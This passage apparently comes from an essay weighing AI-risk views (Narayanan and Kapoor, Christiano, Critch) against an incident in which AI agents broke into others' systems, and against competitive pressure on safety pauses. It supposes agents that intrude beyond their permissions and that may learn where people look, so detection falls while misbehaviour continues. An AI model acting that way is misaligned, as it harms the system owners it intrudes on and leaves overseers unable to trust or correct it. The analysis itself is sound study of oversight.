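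Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the same events as evidence for their view. An accident happened, the company tightened its controls, and a government began to write rules, much as governments did for cars and aircraft. Their view differs from Christiano's only on what the repairs achieve. If the agents have learned not to break into other people's systems, similar incidents should become rarer even where nobody thought to look. If they have learned where people look, the number of published cases will fall while outsiders like the Nightingale collective keep finding new ones.

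Competition will also put pressure on the caution. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch cites AI companies' safety standards as an existing example of a process that no single company controls, because any company that holds to its standards falls behind. A two-week pause is weak evidence against this, since it loses a company little ground when the leaders are up to two months apart. A six-month pause by one company alone would be much stronger evidence, but no company was known to have tried one by December 2026.
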